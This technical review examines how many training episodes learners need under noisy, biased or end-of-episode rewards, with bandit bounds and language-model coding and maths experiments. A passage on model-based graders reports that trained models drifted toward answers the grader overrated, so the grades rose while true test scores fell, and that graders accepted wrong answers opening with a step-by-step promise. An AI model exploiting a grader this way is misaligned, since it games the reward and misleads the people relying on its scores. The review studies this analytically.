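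Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether wrong grades only slow this process or change where it ends. In their mathematical model, the probability of a wrong answer changes at a rate proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the grades. That probability falls if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and rises if J is negative. They conclude that when J is positive, training takes about 1/J times as many steps as it would with correct grades, so about twice as many at J = 0.5.

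This is consistent with the 1/J² rule, which gives the number of graded answers a learner needs to tell the right direction from luck. The model follows only the average update, so it describes training in which every step already uses enough answers to average that luck out.

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded its answers with correct unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. Qwen saw each problem twice and wrote eight answers each time. They ran each setting five times. Qwen solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first attempt before training, and the following shares afterwards.

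| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory well. The experiment can't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same result as clean training, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. Rad and colleagues remain agnostic on this point. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also faster than it would be if its speed were proportional to J. One possible reason they mention is that the model wrote longer answers as it got worse, and answers over the length limit automatically scored zero, which would have pushed J down further.

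At J = 0.3, rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but it contradicts the result they cite, which is that the last errors disappear faster when the grader never rejects a correct answer. The speed J/σ explains the difference better. When only 12.8% of answers are correct, a grader that rejects 70% of the correct ones and accepts no wrong ones gives mostly zeros, so σ is about 0.19. A grader that accepts all the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones gives more mixed grades, so σ is about 0.44. At the same J, early learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with the first grader.

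Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a higher tolerance for noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per group, and tested it on 90 others. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results of a group with a fixed probability, so a noise rate of 20% means J = 0.6. Over two late checkpoints, the clean runs had an average score of 0.890, which is roughly the share of unit tests passed. Noise rates of up to 20% lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by 2.0 points. At 40%, the best score in each run averaged 8.3 points below the clean runs. These losses are uncertain, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

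These results are compatible with the 1/J² rule, because luck plays almost no part in the task. A program gets the same test results every time it runs, so the gap between a passing and a failing answer is close to 1 rather than 0.05. Each problem also came up about 33 times, and Plesner and colleagues decided separately each time whether to invert the grades. The majority of 33 such grades would be right almost always at 20% noise, about 99% of the time at 30% and about 88% at 40%. The measured losses follow a similar pattern, although training is not a majority vote. Rad and colleagues showed their model each problem only twice, which gave errors less chance to cancel out.

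The effect of noise also depends on how the errors are grouped. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891 when whole groups were inverted, 0.864 when the results of individual answers were inverted, and 0.854 when individual tests were inverted, compared with 0.900 for clean training. J is 0.8 in all three noisy cases. Inverting a whole group only reverses the ranking of its answers, while independent errors scramble it. With 16 answers per group, at least one answer is inverted in 81% of groups. The comparisons with individual errors rest on only two runs each.

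Experiments by Cai and colleagues suggest that standard training doesn't use all the information in noisy grades. They trained models on mathematics with a grader that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. Standardising scores within a group cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales them, so they applied two corrections at a later stage. One uses the corrected reward described above. The other gives rejected answers a weight of −0.8 and accepted answers +0.2. The average weight is then 0 for a correct answer and −0.7 (−J) for a wrong one, so on average training pushes down only wrong answers. Both corrections brought results close to those of clean training. Neither adds information about which answers are correct, so the uncorrected method must have needed noticeably more episodes than the minimum.

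### Can a model improve under random rewards?

A grader that flips a coin has J = 0, so its grades contain no information about which answers are correct. Plesner and colleagues nevertheless describe a dispute about such cases. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen models can learn from incorrect rewards in mathematics. In response, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argued that noise does hurt performance. Both claims can be true, since a model may improve under bad rewards and still end up worse than it would have with good ones.

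Both coding experiments included a setting with J = 0. Rad and colleagues measured a gain of 0.6 percentage points. Plesner and colleagues measured a much larger gain, with the average best score rising from 0.49 before training to 0.60. But they deducted 0.25 points from every answer without a properly marked block of code, and they added no noise to this penalty. Early answers often ran out of space, so the model could raise its score just by learning to provide a properly marked block.

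Gains under random rewards can therefore come from a part of the reward that isn't random, or from a change in style that brings out abilities the base model already has. Neither would contradict the lower bound, which concerns evidence about which answers are better. The coding experiments don't establish how large such gains are in mathematics, where the dispute began.

### Errors that depend on the answer

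More episodes average out grading errors only if the errors affect all options alike. Cai and colleagues also tested a grader with uneven errors. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats, but 45% of those in unusual ones, such as a decimal in place of the expected form. It accepted 20% of wrong answers in any format.

Suppose A's answers are in an unusual format and B's in an ordinary one. The grader accepts A's answers with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.39, and B's with probability 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.575. B looks much better, although A is correct more often, and more episodes tend to make the learner more certain of the wrong choice. Checking that the grader does better than chance would not reveal the problem, because J is positive for both formats (0.35 and 0.75).

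In the actual experiment, the errors were also permanent, so the same answer to a problem always received the same grade. Uncorrected training reduced the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Both corrections raised it to over 31%, even though they assume fixed error rates. These results don't show that such corrections repair a wrong ranking in general, because the grader still tended to give correct answers higher grades than wrong ones within each format. The corrections also changed how training uses the grades, which may explain part of the gain.

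The smaller the gap Δ between two options, the less bias it takes to reverse their ranking. If grading errors give the worse option an undeserved advantage of b in its average grade, the ranking reverses once b exceeds JΔ. With J = 0.8, that threshold is 0.04 at a gap of 0.05, but only 0.008 at a gap of 0.01. More episodes reduce the random error but don't affect b. With σ = 0.5, the random error in the difference between the two averages falls to 0.01 after 5,000 tries of each option. If b could be as large as 0.01, collecting much more data than that is of little use.

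Recorded outcomes can be biased in this way even without an automatic grader. A surgeon who turns away high-risk patients will have a higher patient survival rate than an equally skilled colleague who accepts them, and a longer record only makes the misleading difference look more certain.

Model-based graders are especially prone to such errors. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which these graders, including GPT-4o, accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step. In their own experiments, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grades from a simple rule-based checker raised its average score from 25.2% to 41.1%, while training it on a language model's grades raised the score only to 29.6%. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the language model's grades lowered its score from 12.6% to 8.7%. A grader with fixed error rates should lower the score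 only if it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, so errors that depend on the answer are a more likely cause.

Training can also make a grader less reliable, because the learner moves towards whatever answers the grader overrates. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 early on and then fell to 0.652, while the grades it received kept rising. They could see this decline only because they also ran the real tests. Both graders recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The cause is not certain, because each grader had only one run and the graders differed in more than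 one way.

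## Many options, many situations and the information in one result

So far the learner has compared two options in one kind of case. Suppose now that A, which succeeds 55% of the time, has nine alternatives that each succeed 50% of the time. Trying one of them reveals nothing about the other eight, so the learner needs separate evidence about each.

To find out how much, imagine a world in which one rival is slightly better than A and everything else stays the same. Only tries of that rival can rule this world out. For Gaussian rewards, each such try yields Δ²/(2σ²) of evidence, so every rival needs at least

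(2σ²/Δ²) × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

tries. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 530 tries at a gap of 0.05, 133 at a gap of 0.10 and 33 at a gap of 0.20. The total cost therefore grows as the sum of σ²/Δ² over the inferior options. Close rivals dominate this sum, since one rival at a gap of 0.05 costs as much as sixteen at a gap of 0.20.

The nine rivals need 4,770 tries between them, and A needs tries too. Garivier and Kaufmann's general bound counts both. If all K − 1 rivals have the same gap, it comes to

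(1 + √(K − 1))² × (2σ²/Δ²) × kl(δ, 1 − δ),

which is 2,120 episodes for two options, 8,480 for ten and about 63,500 for a hundred. The cost per option falls slightly as K grows, because each try of A helps to rule out every rival.

A learner that accepts any option within ε of the best still has to try all of them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that every method needs on the order of (K/ε²) log(1/δ) episodes on some problem with K options. In their proof, the options are coins. One lands heads slightly more than half the time and the others exactly half the time, except that one of the others may be better still. A method that rarely tries some coin would get much the same results if that coin were the exception, so it would too often overlook the best coin. The constant in the proof is very small, so with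 ten options, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the bound is only about 50 episodes.

A method called median elimination matches this growth. It tries every option equally often, drops the half with the lower average results, and repeats with more tries for each remaining option. The tries per option grow more slowly than the number of options shrinks, so the total number of tries stays proportional to K.

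A learner that knows all K success rates, but not which option has which, needs fewer episodes on average to find a good option. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the expected number then grows as (K + log(1/δ))/ε² instead of K log(1/δ)/ε². With 100 options and δ = 0.001, and ignoring constants, this is 107/ε² instead of 691/ε². The learner can drop poor options on modest evidence and needs high confidence only in the one it picks. The guaranteed maximum number of episodes still grows as K log(1/δ)/ε².

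### When the learner doesn't know how close the rivals are

For a learner that roughly knows the size of each gap, the number of episodes needed scales with the sum of 1/Δ², called H. In 2016, Chen and Li conjectured how many more a learner without this knowledge needs. Their conjecture groups inferior options whose gaps lie within a factor of two of each other. If p is a group's share of H, the *gap entropy* is the sum of p ln(1/p) over the groups, and the conjectured number of episodes grows as H × (ln(1/δ) + gap entropy), where δ is the learner's tolerated error. *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture* (Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto, 2026) gives a short calculation that motivates the formula. The learner has to divide δ among the groups, and the division that requires the fewest episodes gives each group an allowance of δp. A group with a smaller share of H gets a smaller allowance,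 which raises the factor multiplying its share from ln(1/δ) to ln(1/δ) + ln(1/p).

Chen, Li and Qiao had proved the lower bound only for gaps that are powers of two, and only for methods that never need more tries after an inferior option is removed. In September 2026, Aronow and colleagues announced a proof without these restrictions, followed the same month by Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026) in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*. Both proofs cover Gaussian rewards with a unique best option and average the number of tries over all ways of labelling the options. Each group also constructs a single algorithm that, without knowing the gaps, reaches the bound up to a constant factor, apart from an extra (1/Δ²) ln ln(1/Δ) for the closest rival, the term Farrell found for two options.

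There is good reason to believe the result, though it is very new. Yao and colleagues say that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, did most of the derivation, and that they checked the main theorems with Lean 4, a program that verifies formal proofs. They also say that nobody outside the project has reviewed the formal development. The second proof uses a closely related lower-bound argument but a different algorithm, so it gives some independent support.

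The gap entropy has a modest effect in practice. In an example adapted from Yao and colleagues, 16 options have a gap of 1/2, four have a gap of 1/4 and one has a gap of 1/8. Each group contributes 64 to H, so the gap entropy is ln 3, or 1.1, compared with 3.0 for ln(1/δ) at δ = 0.05. If all gaps lie between 0.001 and 1, there are at most ten groups and the entropy can't exceed 2.3. The constant is 1/5 in the lower bound and 6.4 × 10¹³ in the formally checked upper bound, so the theorem establishes how the number of episodes grows but gives no usable estimate of it.

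### Separate situations and shared rules

Suppose cases come in 1,000 kinds, and that what works in one says nothing about the others. The learner then faces 1,000 separate bandit problems. If each has two options with success rates of 55% and 50%, it needs 2,120 episodes per situation, or 2.12 million in total. *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same idea for problems with many steps. Its proof places bandit problems in the states of a decision process, and the resulting bound grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. (The learner in that paper explores before it knows what the rewards will be.)

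The total number of episodes depends on how many mistakes the learner may make. With 95% confidence in each situation, it still chooses wrongly in about 50 of the 1,000 situations, for an average loss of 0.0025 per case. Being right in all 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 7,900 episodes in each. If an average loss of 0.01 is acceptable, the learner can be wrong in a fifth of the situations, and the bound falls to about 665 episodes in each.

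A learner that can't choose its cases is slow to learn rare situations. It needs about 21 million cases to get 2,120 tries at a situation that comes up once in 10,000.

At the other extreme, A is better than B by the same margin in every situation. If the learner knows that one option is best everywhere, it can combine all its results and needs only 2,120 episodes in total. Most problems lie between these extremes. The best choice varies with the situation, but it follows a rule that the learner can apply to situations it has rarely or never seen.

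Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate rules, each of which picks one of K options in every situation. It can evaluate all of them with one experiment. In each episode it picks an option at random, and afterwards it scores every rule on the episodes in which the random choice happened to be the one that rule would have made. Each rule gets about one episode in K. The probability that luck badly distorts a given rule's score falls exponentially with the number of episodes, so guarding against N such distortions adds only a term in ln N. By a standard inequality (Bernstein's), about

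8K ln(2N/δ)/ε²

episodes are enough to find a rule within ε of the best on the list. The table gives this number for K = 4 and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Candidate rules | ln N | Episodes that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rules | 6.9 | 136,000 |
| 1 million rules | 13.8 | 224,000 |
| Rules with 20 weights, each with 100 possible values | 92 | 1.2 million |
| Every possible combination of choices in 1,000 situations | 1,386 | 17.8 million |

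These are upper bounds, so a better method may need fewer episodes. Going from a thousand rules to a million adds only 65% to the total. For rules with d adjustable weights, ln N is proportional to d, so the number of episodes grows with the number of weights, which is the dimension of the set of rules. The last row treats the situations as unrelated, which makes ln N equal to 1,000 × ln 4, so the number of episodes is proportional to the number of situations. In the other three rows, the number of situations doesn't matter. A million candidate rules take 224,000 episodes whether they apply to 1,000 situations or to a billion.

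This saving depends on the list containing a good rule. Suppose A is better than B by 0.05 in half of all cases, and B is better than A by 0.05 in the rest. A learner that considers only "always A" and "always B" will find no difference between them. Either rule loses 0.025 per case on average compared with the best policy, and more episodes don't reduce that loss. A longer list could include a rule that distinguishes the two kinds of case, but it would also have a larger ln N. The learner also has to fix the list before it sees the results, because a rule invented to fit past results can score well on them by luck.

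The guarantee covers only the mix of situations in the training data. A rule that loses 0.5 per case in a situation that makes up 1% of training cases loses 0.005 per case on average, well within a tolerance of 0.05. If that situation later makes up half of all cases, the rule's average loss rises to 0.25 per case.

### How much one result can reveal

Counting information gives a lower bound on the number of episodes that any learning method needs. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The KL divergences in the earlier sections use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

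Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. Their environment has n states with m actions in each, and every set of transition probabilities is equally likely at the start. Swapping action labels turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely one where another is, so each of the mⁿ possible policies is equally likely to be optimal. Learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, or n log₂ m bits.

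The same argument applies to separate bandit problems if every option is equally likely to be the best in each situation. With 1,000 situations and four options, an optimal policy contains 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 bits, or 1,386 nats.

A success-or-failure result contains at most one bit of information, and it contains that much only if the learner expects success half the time and luck plays no part. If the best option succeeds 55% of the time and the others 50%, the KL divergence between the best option's results and another's is only about 0.0050 nats, or 0.0072 bits. Dividing 1,386 by 0.0050 gives about 277,000 episodes.

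That simple division hides several steps. One is that the learner doesn't need certainty. Fano's inequality covers this case. To pick the right one of M equally likely possibilities with an error probability of at most δ, the learner needs at least

(1 − δ) ln M − ln 2

nats of information. Here M is 4¹⁰⁰⁰, so a learner that gets all 1,000 situations right with 95% confidence needs 1,316 nats, or about 263,000 episodes. If it only has to be right in 95% of the situations, a version of the inequality applied to each situation gives 1,133 nats and about 226,000 episodes.

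As in the two-option derivation, the division also assumes that information adds up across episodes and that the learner can't gain more by choosing cleverly what to try. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, define the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level as the least information needed to choose actions that earn that much on average. For a learner that accepts less than the optimal reward, the number to divide by the information per episode is the bit-equivalent of the reward it accepts.

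The weakest step is the use of 0.0050 nats, which measures how fast evidence accumulates against one specific wrong world. But the learner starts without knowing whether the option it tries is the best one. If it thinks the chances are even, it expects success 52.5% of the time. The true rate is 0.025 above or below that, which is half the distance between the two possible rates. Halving the distance cuts the information to a quarter, about 0.00125 nats, and any other belief yields less information. The lower bound for getting every situation right with 95% confidence therefore rises from 263,000 to about 1.05 million episodes.

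Even the estimate of 277,000 episodes assumes the learner knows that the success rates are 55% and 50%. If it doesn't, the formula for K options with equal gaps gives about 3,960 episodes per situation, or roughly 4 million in total, for 95% confidence in each situation. So 277,000 is a safe minimum for learning the full optimal policy, but a realistic number is more than ten times as high.

Each further try of the same option also reveals less than the last. For a problem with K options and Gaussian noise, Zhu and Van Roy show that the total information after T episodes grows at most in proportion to K log T. Suppose the learner thinks that an option's average lies within about 0.05 of some value, and the noise in each result has σ = 0.5. The first 100 results then provide about 0.35 nats and the first 1,000 about 1.2, so ten times as many results give only about 3.5 times the information.

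Prior knowledge reduces what the learner has to find out. If the learner already picks the best option with 90% probability in each situation, and the other three options are equally likely to be best otherwise, each situation contains 0.63 bits of uncertainty instead of 2. If the situations share a rule, the learner needs even less information. Identifying one of a million equally likely rules takes only 20 bits, and the simple division then gives a minimum of about 2,800 episodes.

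A correct answer can give a learner far more information than a reward. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical study of ideal learners, a learner that gets only rewards needs at least about one round for each bit in the shortest description of the rule it is learning. It often needs many more, because successes are rare at first. Suitable examples of correct answers can teach the same rule in far fewer rounds.

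### Few bits per episode in language models

This difference between examples and rewards has led to a dispute about training language models. These models first learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Outcome training then starts from the resulting base model. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared the two stages in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). He estimates that each token of text provides about 3 bits of information during most of the first stage. In outcome training, a model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long task, before it receives at most one bit. He concludes that an hour of outcome training provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of the first stage.

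The comparison is even less favourable when the model rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the average result contains only 0.011 bits, because failure is nearly certain. A correct answer to copy would provide about 10 bits if the model gave that answer a probability of 1 in 1,000.

If the model learns only from whether it succeeded, Ord's ceiling is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. It does not establish how much information the task requires. Ord notes that some text has very limited value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. He also notes that graded scores for partial success could raise the ceiling, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

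Critics of this kind of argument say that most of the information in ordinary text has little to do with any particular task, whereas every bit of an outcome reward concerns success at it. A base model already close to a good policy needs only a small correction, so a few relevant bits can be enough. They point out that outcome training often brings large gains within a few hundred or thousand steps, and sometimes within ten.

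The coding experiment by Rad and colleagues supports the claim that few bits can be enough. With correct grades, each run used about 164,000 graded answers. These provided at most one bit each, or less than one bit for every 18,000 of the model's roughly three billion parameters. The share of problems solved still rose from 12.8% to 20.8%. The number of bits available also makes fast early progress less puzzling. Each step used about 116 graded answers, so ten steps could provide more than 1,000 bits, and choosing among a million rules takes only about 20 bits.

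Other parts of the reply are speculative. Critics say that outcome training often works better than having a model imitate its own successful answers, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. They attribute this to noise, because most of those tokens have little to do with why an answer succeeded. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the number of bits per episode. Neither side measures how many bits separate a given base model from good performance on a given task, and without that number we can't use the information count to predict when outcome training will stop helping.

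Ord's own explanation for the success of outcome training is also a conjecture. He suggests that the shortage of information limits breadth more than depth, so that models improve greatly at the tasks they train on and gain less elsewhere. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he separately uses benchmark data from OpenAI's models to estimate that outcome training needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on this are thin. Even if the estimate is right, a fixed shortage of information wouldn't explain it, because such a shortage would multiply the computation needed for every level of performance by the same factor, while Ord's estimate implies that each further gain requires a larger multiple. That could happen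 if episodes became longer during training, because each bit of information would then take more computation.

The successes in mathematics and programming come from tasks where luck hardly affects the outcome. In a judgment task where the right decision succeeds 55% of the time and the wrong one 50%, the same 164,000 episodes would provide at most about 1,180 bits, and only about 300 by the stricter calculation. Either amount would in principle be enough to pick one of a million rules shared across situations, but not to learn the best of four options in each of 1,000 unrelated situations.

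## Long episodes with one result at the end

So far, every result has followed a single decision. A course of treatment or a negotiation involves many decisions, and often the only result is whether it worked in the end. The learner then has to use that one result to judge all H decisions in the episode.

The standard worst-case bound, by Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, assumes that the learner observes a reward at every step, which is more feedback than one result at the end. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound grows as H³SA/ε² if the reward at each step can be as high as 1, and as HSA/ε² if the total reward for an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With H = 20 steps, S = 100 states, A = 10 actions and ε = 0.05, HSA/ε² is 8 million episodes.

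If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool what it observes at different steps. The same proof technique then gives H² instead of H³. On the 0-to-1 scale, the number of episodes no longer depends on the horizon and falls from 8 million to 400,000.

Step rewards add no information in the hard problem that the bound is based on, so the bound doesn't show how much they help. The only state that gives a reward in that problem is one the learner can never leave, so the total reward contains the same information as the separate rewards. Step rewards help when several decisions each contribute to the total.

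### Twenty small decisions

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a chain of H decisions, each with two possible actions that have no effect on later steps. Each step is scored from 0 to 1. The right action earns (1 + Δ)/2 on average and the wrong one (1 − Δ)/2, so the gap within a single step is Δ. If the whole episode is scored from 0 to 1 instead, one right choice raises the expected score by only Δ/H.

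For example, with H = 20 and Δ = 0.1, a treatment might involve 20 dosing decisions, after which the patient either recovers or doesn't. Each correct dose raises the probability of recovery by half a percentage point, from 45% if every dose is wrong to 55% if every dose is right. Random dosing gives 50%, so perfect dosing beats it by 5 percentage points, the same margin by which A beats B.

Suppose the learner picks all doses at random. For each of the 20 decisions, it then compares the average result of the episodes in which it took one action with the average of those in which it took the other. After n episodes, each average covers about n/2 of them. If a single result has standard deviation s, the difference between the two averages has a random error of about 2s/√n. This error is as large as the effect e of the choice when

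n = 4s²/e².

With that many episodes, the learner picks the right action at any given step about 84% of the time. To be right at all 20 steps with 95% confidence, it needs about eight times as many.

The values of s and e depend on what the learner gets to see.

| What the learner sees | Effect of one choice (e) | Noise (s) | Episodes | H = 20, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail for every step | Δ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/Δ² | 100 |
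| Only the number of passes | Δ = 0.1 | √H/2 = 2.2 | H/Δ² | 2,000 |
| Only whether the patient recovers | Δ/H = 0.005 | 0.5 | H²/Δ² | 40,000 |

Ren and Xie analyse only the last kind of feedback on this chain. The other two rows apply the same arithmetic to the same chain and do not come from their paper.

Learning from a summed score takes more episodes than learning from separate grades because chance variation in the other 19 steps obscures the effect of each one. Learning from recovery takes still more because recovery also depends on chance. In this example, the probability of recovery equals the share of steps passed, so a patient with 11 passes out of 20 has a 55% chance of recovering, and one with 10 passes has a 50% chance.

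When the learner varies all the doses at once, each episode counts towards all 20 comparisons. Varying one dose at a time would take 40,000 episodes per dose, or 800,000 in total.

No analysis of the same data could reduce the 40,000 episodes by more than about half, as we can show by counting information the way we did for separate situations. With random doses, one recovery result provides at most about Δ²/(2H) = 0.00025 nats about which doses are right. Getting 84% of the 20 decisions right takes about 5.1 nats, so any method needs at least about 20,000 such episodes.

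Adding up the steps does not by itself mean that the learner needs many episodes. If the learner saw the exact expected total, with no luck in it, it could try one set of doses and then change them one at a time, noting whether the total rose or fell. This would take 21 episodes, however small Δ is.

When the learner sees only whether the patient recovers, the number of episodes needed depends on how much each choice changes the probability of recovery, not on the number of steps in itself. If one of the 20 doses accounted for the whole difference between 45% and 55%, its effect would be 0.10, and 100 episodes would be enough to reach the same 84% accuracy on that dose. The other 19 comparisons would show only noise, but mistakes there would do no harm. Longer episodes require more data when they divide a fixed total advantage among more decisions. With 100 doses instead of 20, and the same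 45% and 55% at the extremes, the learner would need a million episodes instead of 40,000.

### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie prove that no method can avoid this growth when it learns from a fixed record of random choices. On their scale, where an episode can earn up to H, reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes. On the 0-to-1 scale, this becomes H²/ε².

Their proof treats the correct sequence of actions as unknown. It selects at least e^(H/8) possible sequences, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of their steps, and shows that the correct one can't be identified from too few recovery results. Like other worst-case bounds, this one is useful for showing how the required number of episodes grows, not for estimating it. With H = 20 and Δ = 0.1, the proof's formula gives only about 156 episodes, and the proof strictly covers only longer chains with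 smaller gaps.

Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for learners that see a reward at every step. They conclude that replacing the step rewards with one label adds a single factor of H. On the chain, however, the increase from 100 episodes to 40,000 is a factor of 400, or H².

The difference arises because the H³ bound comes from another problem, the hardest one for a learner with step rewards, in which it must also find out where its actions lead. The learner doesn't have to find this out on the chain, so the chain with a grade at every step is easier than that worst case. To compare the two, let Δ be proportional to the tolerated shortfall, since random choices on the chain fall short by Δ/2 on the 0-to-1 scale.

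| Problem | Feedback | Scale from 0 to H | Scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case with step rewards | Every step | H³/ε² | H/ε² |
| Chain | Every step | H²/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Chain | Summed score | H³/ε² | H/ε² |
| Chain | One success-or-failure label | H⁴/ε² | H²/ε² |

Dividing the last row by the first gives Ren and Xie's factor of H, which compares the hardest known problems under two kinds of feedback. Dividing the last row by the second gives H², the factor by which grading every step would reduce the number of episodes needed for this task.

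Ren and Xie also give a method, OPAC, for more general problems. It looks for step rewards whose totals fit the observed results, together with consistent estimates of the reward still to come from each situation. Among the combinations that fit reasonably well, it favours those that give the current policy a low value compared with the actions in the data. This keeps it from relying on actions whose value the data leave uncertain. It then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated value and repeats.

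The guarantee for OPAC also grows as H⁴/ε², and Ren and Xie describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. One of the omitted factors is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward rules. The chain has 2^H possible answer keys, so this logarithm is proportional to H there. Including it gives the guarantee at least one more factor of H than the lower bound. The simple comparison of averages does not need this extra factor on the chain, so growth as H² on the 0-to-1 scale is correct for the chain. It is unclear from these two bounds whether other problems of similar size are harder.

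### When every step has to be right

On the chain, 19 right doses are slightly better than 18. Suppose instead that the treatment always works if all 20 doses are right and always fails otherwise. Then only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences succeeds.

Ren and Xie prove that a learner with a record of random choices needs on the order of 2^H episodes in this case. With 262,144 episodes, a quarter of the number of sequences, the learner's policy still falls short of the best one by at least 1/8 on average for some answer key. A learner that chooses its own sequences doesn't do much better. It needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the right one, because each failure rules out only the sequence just tried.

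If every step were graded, one episode would be enough, because a pass would show that the action was right and a fail would show that the other action was. With only one result at the end, a failure after 19 right doses looks exactly like a failure after none. This problem is not noise, so more episodes would not average it out.

Ren and Xie define a coefficient that measures how much information an outcome hides in this way. It compares how much two candidate sets of step rewards differ step by step with how much their outcomes differ. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the squares of these differences, averaged over the data. It is 1 for the possible answer keys on the summed chain, and more than 10 million if all 20 steps have to be right. A version of OPAC can learn with a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with H if this coefficient and a related one are moderate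 and some further conditions hold.

Real tasks can have this structure. A single invalid step can ruin a mathematical proof, and Ren and Xie argue that methods for training models to check mathematical reasoning in effect require every step to be correct. But 2^H applies to a learner that starts by guessing. A learner that already picks the right action 95% of the time at each of the 20 steps succeeds in 36% of its episodes.

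### Step rewards that cancel

The number of episodes needed can also be exponential when each episode has only two steps and the total reward is an ordinary sum. Chen and colleagues constructed a problem in which the learner chooses from a long list of directions in d-dimensional space, and one hidden direction on the list is the best. The first step's reward rises steadily as the choice gets closer to the hidden direction, with a bonus for choosing exactly that direction. The second step's reward falls by as much as the first step's reward rises, not counting the bonus.

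The steady rise and fall cancel in the total. Every wrong direction averages 2/3 and the right one averages 7/9, so a learner that sees only totals can't tell whether it is close. It has to try the directions on the list one by one, and there can be about 1.5^(d/2) of them. That is a manageable 57 for d = 20, but about 640 million for d = 100.

A learner that sees the reward for each step can use the second reward on its own. This reward changes steadily with the chosen direction, so a result from any direction helps locate the hidden one. The number of episodes then grows only as d²/ε², which is a million for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

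The learner in this example already knows where each action leads and has only two rewards to tell apart. It needs exponentially many episodes only because adding the rewards together loses information.

### The case for equivalence

Other results seem to suggest the opposite. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in H.

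Their method turns one kind of data into the other. The learner starts with a record of episodes and their totals, and a list of candidate rules for the step rewards. It uses half of the record to find the rule whose totals fit best. It then fills in the missing step rewards in the other half and passes the result to any algorithm that needs them. With n episodes, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most on the order of

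H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(N/δ)/n),

where N is the number of candidate rules and C is a coverage ratio that compares how often the policy and the data make each choice in each situation. An error of ε therefore takes on the order of H³ × C × ln(N/δ)/ε² episodes. Jia and colleagues keep the total reward between 0 and 1, so this needs no conversion.

Errors in the credit given to individual doses can cancel out. A rule that gives dose 3 too much credit and dose 4 too little may fit the totals as well as the true rule does, but rank the doses wrongly. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors do limited damage if episodes in the data often reach the same situation by different routes.

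On the chain, for example, step 11 looks the same whatever the learner did in the first ten steps, so the data pair many different first halves with many different second halves. If a rule's error in the first half depended on the actions taken there, no error in the second half could cancel it in every pairing, and the totals would fit badly. Constant errors in the two halves can cancel, but they affect every policy equally and don't change the ranking.

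With this argument, the guarantee can depend on coverage of individual choices. On the chain, random data contain each right dose half the time, so C is 2. Earlier analyses used coverage of whole episodes, and only about one random episode in a million contains all 20 right doses.

### Exploring with totals alone

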